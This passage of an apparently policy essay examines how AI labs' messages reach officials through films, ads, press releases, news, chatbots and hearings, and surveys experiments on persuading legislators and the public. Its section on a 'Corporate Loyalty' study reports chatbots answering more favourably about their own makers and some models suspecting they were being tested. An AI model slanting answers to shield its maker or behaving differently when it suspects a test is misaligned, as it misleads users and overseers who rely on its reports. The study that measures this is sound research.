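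AlphaGo's influence on Chinese policy is less clear. It beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and the State Council published a national AI plan that July. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Yet China had already issued a three-year AI action plan in May 2016, and two months is little time to write a national strategy that runs to 2030. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol a year earlier is a more plausible influence than the one against Ke, but it would have been one of several, alongside industrial plans that already favoured advanced computing.

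The documentary *AlphaGo* came out too late to explain either decision. It premiered at a festival in April 2017, more than a year after South Korea's announcement, and had its general release that September, after China had published its plan. The film may have shaped how people remember the match, including people who now cite the match as the moment when governments began to take AI seriously.

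### Films and advertisements

Greg Kohs, who directed *AlphaGo*, later made *The Thinking Game* (2024), which Google DeepMind released free on YouTube in November 2025. He filmed the company and its co-founder Demis Hassabis over five years. The film builds towards AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has been very useful to biologists.

AlphaFold is a real achievement and a flattering example. It does one scientific job, and researchers can check its predictions against laboratory measurements. The harder safety questions concern general-purpose models that write code, use the internet and may notice when someone is testing them. A legislator could leave the film rightly admiring AlphaFold but knowing no more about whether the company's next general-purpose model is safe to release. Viewers who conclude from AlphaFold that it is safe make that inference themselves,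 so it is hard to accuse the film of saying anything false.

Anthropic's advertisements for the February 2026 Super Bowl used a staged failure. In one, a man asks an AI adviser, played by a human actor, how to communicate better with his mother. The adviser begins sensibly and then recommends a dating site for meeting older women. Anthropic promised in the campaign that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no advertising. OpenAI had recently announced plans to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman called the campaign dishonest because OpenAI had said it would keep advertisements separate from answers.

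The campaign did raise a safety issue of a kind, since a chatbot that secretly serves an advertiser could manipulate people who confide in it. But a fictional failure, like a hand-picked success, doesn't show viewers how often an AI behaves that way. The advertisement also presented Anthropic as trustworthy on an issue where it compared well with its rival, and left out the risks its system cards discuss at length, such as bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A thirty-second television advertisement would be a poor place to explain those risks, but people who know Anthropic mainly from the campaign will have come away believing that the danger of AI is manipulative advertising.

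The Super Bowl draws more than 100 million viewers in the United States, many times the early audience of the GPT-4 broadcast or the Gemini film. Audience figures don't distinguish legislators and researchers from other viewers, and a view can mean anything from a few seconds to a whole film. They can't show whether an official watched, or whether the official would have reached a different view after reading the same company's test results. Durbin's napkin suggests that many officials may know a demonstration only from what other people wrote about it.

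## News coverage and chatbots as carriers of lab messages

Officials and researchers probably learn of many lab announcements from news stories, and increasingly from chatbots, without opening the original documents. A journalist can mention risks and quote critics that the lab left out, or repeat the lab's account almost unchanged. A chatbot can also do either, but the AI company that built it may be the subject of the story.

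### From announcement to story

Before a launch, a lab often sends reporters a press release or gives a few of them early access under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The embargo gives those reporters time to read the material and phone an outside expert, but it also lets the lab choose who gets a head start. Other reporters have to catch up within hours. The company is usually the easiest source to reach, and few newsrooms could rerun its tests even with more time. In the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, who led a study of British AI coverage, pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting.

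Heavy coverage can make a lab's claim look better supported than it is. In the earlier made-up example, the lab's reassurance raised a regulator's confidence in a model from 90% to 93%. If ten newspapers repeat the statement without checking it, the regulator still has only one piece of evidence and should stay at 93%. A regulator who mistook the stories for ten independent assessments, each as reliable as the lab's, would become 99.9% sure.

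### Whom journalists quote and how they write

In the British study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, which ranged from smartphones and running shoes to brain preservation. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times the share for government sources and nearly twice the share for academics. Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles.

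These figures don't show that reporters were gullible, because a story about a new phone will quote the company that makes it. The more worrying finding is that journalists often presented AI as a solution to public problems, such as cancer, and rarely asked whether it was the best one.

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, one of the researchers, later reviewed other studies of AI news coverage in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take claims about the technology at face value. But most of the studies he reviewed predate the boom in coverage of generative AI.

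Recent studies of leading newspapers found more scepticism. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that coverage in three US dailies was cautious overall and focused more on everyday uses than on speculation about the future. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. This is consistent with the idea that company sources make coverage more positive, though reporters may also turn to critics mainly for weightier subjects than product launches.

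The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* similarly found that coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023 was more critical than earlier accounts had assumed, despite some fascination with ChatGPT. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* mostly discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy, and held society responsible for ethical problems more often than they held individuals responsible.

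A newspaper can cover the technology industry critically and still depend on it. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* presents a study by the New Protagonist Network, which examined whom The New York Times cited on AI and whom it left out. The network concluded that people in the technology industry had a disproportionate influence on the reporting. A reporter who casts doubt on an executive's claim may still have built the story around it, in which case the executive has influenced what the newspaper covers, even if readers end up unconvinced.

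It is unclear whether the British findings still hold, because the newer studies cover different newspapers and don't repeat the 2018 count of sources. Papers like The New York Times can afford specialist AI reporters, and may have been more critical than the average outlet all along.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 English-language articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Some articles described language models as if they had human-like minds. This was not the dominant style, and its use varied more by outlet than by region. Such wording can repeat company hype, but journalists also use it as shorthand or to criticise the companies.

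### How different media disclose risks

Newspapers compare well with other places where people learn about AI. For *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 English-language items about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024, including news articles, press releases from research institutions, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label the risks each item mentioned.

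Risks to the quality of information, such as invented answers, appeared in 78.9% of news articles, 76.1% of YouTube videos and 56.8% of press releases. TikTok and Reddit users mentioned risks less often. Only 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts mentioned the risk that AI might undermine human relationships in health care. News articles were neutral in tone on average, while YouTube and TikTok videos were the most positive.

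Length explains some of these differences. The median YouTube transcript had 3,228 words and the median TikTok transcript 228, so a YouTuber had far more room to mention a risk. News articles and press releases were closer in length, with medians of 898 and 742 words, so length explains less of the gap between them. Journalists probably add risks that institutions leave out, although Zhou and colleagues didn't match each article to a release.

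People checked a sample of 100 items and found that about 28% of GPT-4o-mini's risk labels were wrong. The difference between 78.9% and 76.1% is therefore meaningless, but errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the much larger gaps.

Fewer than 3% of news articles and press releases explained that a language model generates its answers by probability rather than looking them up, compared with 31% of YouTube videos. A reader who doesn't know this may think a wrong answer is an isolated fault that the company will soon fix.

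### What press releases do to the news

Health researchers have the best evidence on press releases, because they can compare a release with the scientific paper it describes and the news that follows. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and 668 resulting news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, a paper might report that wine drinkers get a disease more often, while the release says that wine causes it.

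Between 33% and 40% of the press releases contained each type of exaggeration. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that contained each type.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release not exaggerated | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release not exaggerated |
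|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Applying animal or other non-human research to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Giving stronger advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

The pattern held up well for causal claims and for non-human research, but disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect the problem was their definition of exaggerated advice, because a journalist who added a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate to a story about its benefits would count as exaggerating.

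These figures show an association, and another possible explanation is that some papers are easier to exaggerate. A press officer and a journalist might each write "causes" about a study of wine and cancer, and the release and the story would then match even if the journalist never opened the release.

A randomised trial can rule this out. For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues received 312 press releases from nine British press offices before publication. They randomly assigned each release to one of four treatments: wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, both changes, or an irrelevant change of synonym. The press offices could reject the suggestions. Researchers who didn't know the assignments then coded 2,257 news stories.

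The effects were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to correct the release's wording, and in 52% when they hadn't. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested one, compared with 10% otherwise, a difference that chance could explain. Adams and colleagues found a much larger difference, though again only an association, when they ignored the random assignment and compared releases by their final content. A statement about cause and effect then appeared in 20% of stories if the release had one and in under 1% if it didn't.

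The trial changed few releases, so small effects were to be expected. Press offices rejected some suggestions, and many had already written cautious drafts. About 40% of releases contained a statement about cause and effect when the researchers had suggested one, compared with 17% when they had not, a gap of 23 percentage points. If a fifth of journalists copy such a statement when they see it, the trial should have raised its frequency in the news by about 4.6 points, and the actual rise was 5 points. This is consistent with journalists copying what is in the release, although the trial was too imprecise to prove that they do.

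The trial also gave press officers little reason to fear that careful wording would reduce coverage. Releases assigned to more accurate wording got into the news as often as the others, at 55% each. Sumner and colleagues had likewise found no clear benefit from exaggeration, though Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Press offices may also improve when outsiders measure their work. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported a fall in overstated causal claims after the original research.

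AI labs' press releases could be more influential than universities' because a health reporter can compare a release with a peer-reviewed paper, while an AI reporter usually has only a system card from the same company. A major lab can also count on coverage, so it would lose even less by including a caveat. Noting that the previous model had scored almost the same might have changed the headline about "less sandbox-breaking behavior" in Claude Mythos 5.2. Researchers could repeat the health studies' method by comparing system cards, launch posts and news stories line by line.

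### Chatbots and their makers' controversies

European mainstream outlets published 293,729 online articles about generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025, according to JRC (2025), the European Commission's research service. That is about 225 a day, more than anyone can read. AI professionals interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* also described trouble keeping up. Chatbots are a tempting way to do so. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) cites a June Pew Research Center survey in which roughly 60% of Americans said they read AI summaries in search engines and another 10% weren't sure whether they had.

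A legislator's aide might therefore ask Claude about a scandal at Anthropic. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether chatbots favour their makers by giving 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. Most of the stories came from The New York Times and Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. The study used 25 questions, such as whether a story was accurate, whether the user should boycott the company and whether the company needed more regulation. Other AI models, which weren't told who had made the chatbot, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company.

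A simple average would mislead, because some companies have milder scandals and some chatbots are kinder to everyone. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this equation:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + question + *θ* × *m* + random error

The named terms correct for models that are generally favourable, stories that are mild, judges that are lenient and questions that are soft. The value of *m* is ½ when the story is about the model's own company and −½ otherwise. After these corrections, *θ*, the partiality, is how much more favourable a company's models are to it than other companies' models are. On a scale from −1 to 1, a *θ* of 0.25 equals one point on the five-point scoring scale.

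| Company | Partiality (*θ*) | 95% confidence interval | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.1 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | About 0 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | About 0 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | About 0 |

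The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. The effect is modest for Anthropic and OpenAI, and a user would be unlikely to notice it in a single answer. It could still matter because the same model answers millions of people, whereas individual journalists' biases differ and partly cancel out.

Finke and Casper chose the companies and the main tests before running the experiment, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a chance finding. They also found no sign that the AI judges favoured their own makers. But the scores measure how favourable an answer was, not whether it was right, so a company's own model could in principle be the only fair one if its rivals' models were too harsh.

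Anthropic's result may be partly due to Claude models doubting that the stories were real. A keyword search for signs that a model suspected a story was made up flagged 22% of the Claude models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. The models may have doubted events that happened after their training data ended, but correcting for this barely changed the estimate, from 0.047 to 0.045. Two Claude models also said they suspected a test in at least 23 answers. But the same two sometimes volunteered that Anthropic had made them and told the user to take that into account, which no other model did.

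At each of the four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model tested was the least partial or tied for least partial. Companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. The labs have since released more advanced models, so the exact figures are out of date.

The experiment can't establish intent. A company might train a model to protect its reputation, or do so by accident, for instance by training it on employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the goal by itself. They cite Anthropic's published instructions for Claude as possible evidence of intent, because these tell it to be careful about causing reputational harm to the company. But the passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and a reader could reasonably take it to mean that Claude should avoid scandalous behavior, rather than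 make excuses for the company.

An aide's simplest precaution is to ask a chatbot from a different company, or to read the story. Researchers face a similar problem when they use AI to analyse texts. Zhou and colleagues had an OpenAI model label the risks in material that included discussion of ChatGPT, though they checked a sample of its labels against labels from people and from a Google model. Finke and Casper tested chatbots only on bad news about companies. Their method could also test whether a chatbot gives a flattering summary of its maker's system card.

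### What coverage can't reveal about officials

Studies of coverage don't record which stories officials read or believed, and officials who follow AI closely have other sources, including private briefings from the labs. Researchers who use news stories to document regulatory capture can count only the contacts between companies and officials that reporters heard about.

Private briefings could make news coverage matter less, because an official who has seen a lab's test results has less need for a journalist's account. They could also strengthen a lab's influence if the official hears the same message in a meeting and in the news, and takes the news report as confirmation. Content analysis can't show which of these is happening. It also can't always show who influenced whom, since officials brief reporters too, and a story that matches a minister's views may have come from the minister's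 office.

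## Experiments on legislators and the public

Officials who read a lab's essay probably differ in other ways from officials who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show how the essay affected its readers. Random assignment removes this problem, as it did in the press-release trial, because the groups should then be alike on average in everything but the message. Experiments on legislators have mostly measured whether they pay attention, while experiments on the public have measured beliefs and opinions about policy.

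### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, tested what gets legislators to look at material about AI. In late 2021, about a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned six versions of the email, which combined three kinds of content with two frames.

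The content was a story, expert information or, as a control, basic background on the think tank with a link to its website. The frame stressed either economic and geopolitical competition or ethical and social effects. One story was about growing competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers also invited the legislators to a webinar that December. They counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

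Stories raised engagement 34% over the control email, and expert information raised it 28%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Legislators were also as willing to look at material framed around ethics as at material framed around competition.

Both percentages are relative to the control group. The article's abstract gives no absolute rates, and neither does the blog post in which Schiff and Schiff summarised the study (and put the effect of stories at 30%). The number of additional offices that engaged depends on those rates. If the researchers divided the offices evenly, about 2,430 received each kind of content. If 2% of the control offices engaged, a 34% increase would bring the rate to 2.7%, or about 17 more offices. If 20% engaged, it would bring the rate to 26.8%, or about 165 more.

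The blog post describes stories as "at least as persuasive as expert information", but clicks and sign-ups measure attention rather than belief, and they may have come from legislators' aides. The control email also gave people less reason to click, since a think tank's website is less interesting than a story.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, as did offices in legislatures with more staff and resources. A lab that wanted to shape a state's first AI law might find willing readers, though the emails in this experiment came from a non-partisan think tank. Legislators might discount an email from a company the law would regulate, or they might open it more readily because the company is famous.

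The politics of AI have also changed since 2021. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of US policymaking on AI, describes how early opportunities for bipartisan work on AI shrank as lobbying became more coordinated and the parties attached AI to issues they already fought over. A legislator who had no opinion on AI in 2021 may now have a party position to defend, and may be less interested in messages that conflict with it.

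Whether a message appears to succeed can depend on how attention is measured. In a trial on another subject, childhood trauma, researchers emailed state legislators either national figures, figures for their own state, or state figures with an estimate of the economic cost. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports that legislators viewed the first email 42.6% more often when it had state and economic data than when it had state data alone. But the state and economic data had no effect on how many legislators clicked through to the policy brief.

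Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails to legislators about drug policy, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. Legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender included their own experience with substance use or their reasons for studying it. When the sender told someone else's story, legislators opened, clicked and replied less often. One of the researchers suggested that legislators may find such stories inauthentic.

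The Penn State study and Schiff and Schiff seem to conflict because they used different comparisons. The Penn State team compared stories with an email that gave the facts, while Schiff and Schiff's control email gave only background on the sender. In both studies, stories about other people did no better than plain facts. A personal story, such as Amodei's account of his father's death, may have a different effect. The trials suggest that opening with such a story could attract more readers in a legislature, but they don't show whether those readers would come to agree with him.

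### When an industry promises to restrain itself

A lab can also try to influence officials by making a voluntary commitment. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that companies can use modest voluntary rules to head off stricter public ones. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental regulation. They measured how much government regulation participants still wanted after considering voluntary environmental programmes that companies had adopted.

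Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This evidence is unusually relevant because the subjects included officials and the experiments measured what people wanted the government to do rather than what they clicked on.

People can want less regulation without having been fooled, because a law has less left to fix if companies really do cut pollution. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, note that self-regulation can be cheaper than public regulation and that replacing public regulation with it may sometimes benefit society, provided the companies make a genuine effort. People are harmed when they lower their demands in return for a promise that the companies don't keep.

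The 2023 White House commitments resemble the programmes in these experiments. They were modest, and most of the leading US labs joined, which is close to the industry-wide participation that most reduced demand for regulation. Officials could also welcome the commitments long before anyone could check them. Wang and colleagues published their audit two years later and found that only five of the 16 companies had publicly reported safety evaluations. If AI commitments work like environmental ones, the announcement may have weakened demand for laws well before that audit.

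The effect may be smaller for AI. People can imagine a factory cutting its emissions by a tenth, but few can say what a company has achieved when it promises to test for dangerous abilities, so the promise may reassure them less. Voluntary commitments can also lead to laws. California's SB 53 made the labs' practice of publishing safety frameworks a legal duty, and legislators might have found this harder if no lab had already published one. An experiment that records opinions just after people hear of a commitment would miss this slower effect.

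Americans prefer government rules for AI when pollsters ask them directly. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

The preference is much weaker when people have to weigh it against other things. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person chose between pairs of made-up proposals whose features varied at random. A proposal could favour safety or innovation, put the government or technology firms in charge, and operate nationally or internationally. The researchers compared these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

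People chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. The gap between government and company control was only around 3 points. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between the two.

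A lab that tells the public "we take safety seriously, so let us handle it" would therefore be using people's strong concern for safety to win them over on who should handle it, which they care about less. That might well work, though Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test it. They found that respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs preferred government control more strongly than others did. Many officials fit that description, but the study did not survey officials as such.

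### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Critics of the labs often object that the labs' warnings of human extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords likewise said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than the products they sell now.

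Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

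Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, participants who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference from the control group in each study that used the same scale.

| Rating after reading about existential risk | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
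|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

The warning headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. Five of the six differences for immediate harms are positive, whereas distraction would make them negative. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and disappeared in the larger June study. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a true fall as large as the one in May is unlikely, though a small one remains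 possible.

People also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that public concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to act on AI, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages fail.

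*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the web forum LessWrong, treated Hoes and Gilardi's result as decisive and said that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

The cautious version is better because the distraction argument combines two claims. The first is that people who worry more about extinction will worry less about bias, and the experiments are good evidence against it. The second is that institutions will neglect bias because legislatures have limited time for hearings and research funders have limited money. A senator can be equally concerned about both problems and still use a committee's one available hearing on extinction. Rating scales don't measure this tradeoff, since respondents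 can give both harms high ratings.

A better test would force a choice, for example by asking legislative staff to divide ten hearings or $100 million among several AI problems after reading one set of headlines or another. Hoes and Gilardi had people rank harms in their earlier studies, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. Their participants were also members of the public who read headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics worry mainly about officials who hear the same warning for years, often in person from the head of a lab.

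### Whether the messenger matters

In theory, people should discount a claim from someone who benefits from being believed. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI and the environment, bad news or nothing. The good news was that AI saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels, and the bad news was that AI uses as much energy as some countries. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist. Because the experiment compared only these two sources, its apparent finding that the source hardly matters may not apply to AI labs, which benefit when people believe good news about AI.

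| Opinion, on a scale from −100 to 100 | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies need stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The messages changed beliefs a lot, but the source made almost no difference. Good news raised optimism by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The source mattered for only one of the outcomes the researchers measured, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be due to chance.

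This is weak evidence that people would believe a lab as readily as a scientist. The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on the same authority, and neither messenger had an obvious stake in the answer. Testing whether people discount speakers who have a stake would have required a version in which an AI company announced that AI was good for the environment.

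The experiment is more informative about how much a change in belief affects support for a policy. Bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised their support for regulation by only 5. Someone who learns that AI uses a great deal of electricity may think existing rules can deal with it, or may already have wanted regulation (the control group's average support was 42). A lab's message could therefore change an official's beliefs about a model but have little effect on the rules the official supports.

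Good news about one kind of AI also affected opinions of another. The optimistic text was about energy efficiency in buildings, but it raised readers' willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people treat different technologies as one thing called AI. If so, a film about AlphaFold could also improve people's opinion of the same company's chatbots. However, the good news did not significantly change expectations about AI's effect on humanity.

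Polls that mention companies suggest Americans take a speaker's interests into account. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe. The government got 30%, Anthropic got 14%, and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Verasight also asked about the rules AI companies propose for their own industry, and 43% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public.

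Suspicion of AI companies may be weakest among people who know least about AI. In an October 2025 poll, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who scored low on a test of AI knowledge were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance on AI's development. A lab's reassurance might therefore work best on an official who is new to the subject. But the institute campaigns for stricter rules, and a poll can't show whether learning about AI would make the same person more sceptical.

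Survey results also differ on whether people who trust AI companies are more likely to oppose regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Both results could be right, because someone who trusts Anthropic may accept regulation, which Anthropic says it wants, but oppose a ban on its products.

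Optimistic messaging can also fail when it promises too much. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), from a consultancy that tests political messages, reports that participants did not believe many of the "miraculous claims" about health in an optimistic script. Executives who open an essay by promising cures for most diseases may meet the same disbelief. But Engagious called the optimistic text the "opposition" script and tested it against one in favour of safety rules, so the script's writers may not have tried very hard to make it convincing. An essay by a lab's chief executive, with more room for argument, might do better.

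### The missing experiment

No published experiment has given working AI regulators a real message from an AI lab and measured what they then believed or did. Malhotra and colleagues included government officials but tested environmental programmes. Schiff and Schiff wrote to legislators about AI, but on behalf of a think tank.

For researchers, the nearest equivalent is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. One of the warnings was from *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published after leaving OpenAI and in which he did not speak for the company. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a similar method on members of the public,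 surveying them before and after they read packets that described AI in either human-like or plainer terms. LaCroix and colleagues' argument about words with two meanings needs this kind of evidence from readers.

Experiments on AI regulators are difficult because there are so few of them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in the summer of 2026. If researchers divided them into two groups of 18, they could reliably detect only a very large effect, one that put the average member of one group above about 80% of the other group. Smaller effects could still matter to policy, but the experiment would probably miss them. To detect them, researchers would have to recruit more widely, for example among legislative aides and civil servants who handle technology.

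Researchers would also need a way to vary the source without lying to officials. They could use METR's summary in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, truthfully introducing the same text to some officials as METR's findings and to others as part of Anthropic's system card. They could then ask both groups how likely the model was to cause serious harm and whether they would request more documents from the company. A second survey a month later would show whether any difference lasted.

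A message could influence policy by reaching someone, changing what they believe, and then changing what they decide. The table matches the existing experiments to these steps. Support for a policy falls between belief and decision.

| Study | Subjects | Treatment | Outcome | Step tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 state legislative offices | Story, expert information or background, from a think tank | Clicks and webinar sign-ups rose 34% with stories and 28% with expert information | Reach |
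| *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* | State legislators | Local and economic data on childhood trauma | More views, no change in clicks | Reach |
| Penn State | Legislators, in five trials | The sender's own story, someone else's or none | More clicks with the sender's own story, fewer with someone else's | Reach |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Voters, activists and government officials | Voluntary environmental programmes | Less demand for strict public rules | Support for a policy |
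| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 people in seven countries | Pairs of made-up AI rules | Strong preference for safety, slight preference for government control | Support for a policy, without a persuasive message |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and Britain | Headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits | More worry about existential risk, no consistent fall in worry about immediate harms | Belief |
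| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people | Messages about extinction or nearer harms | More concern about nearer harms | Belief |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 Americans | Good or bad environmental news from a scientist or journalist | Large changes in belief, smaller ones in support for regulation, almost no effect of source | Belief and support for a policy |

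## Traces of lab messages in hearings, reports and laws

Since nobody has run an experiment on AI regulators, researchers look for the labs' influence in records such as hearing transcripts, committee reports and statutes. When an official and a lab use the same phrase, the official may have picked it up from the lab, but may also have heard it elsewhere or said it first.

### What senators repeated

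Leach analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three assumptions that industry witnesses often invoked and senators accepted. They assumed that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in the nation's interest against rivals such as China.

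She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but she reports in her methods section that 21 people testified and in her findings that ten of sixteen participants represented industry. Her appendix lists 21 names, which would make ten industry witnesses 48% of the total instead of 63%. She labels only eight people there purely as technology industry, and most of those eight worked for companies such as IBM, NVIDIA and makers of software that detects fake recordings. Only two witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran labs.

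Leach found that senators repeated the industry's claims without the qualifications. Her best example compares what Altman said at the first hearing with what Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said at the second.

| | Altman, May 2023 | Blumenthal, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits named | "climate change and curing cancer" | "curing cancer", treating other diseases and helping to stop climate change |
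| When | "one day" | "there are enormously productive uses" |
| Caveat | "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things" | None |

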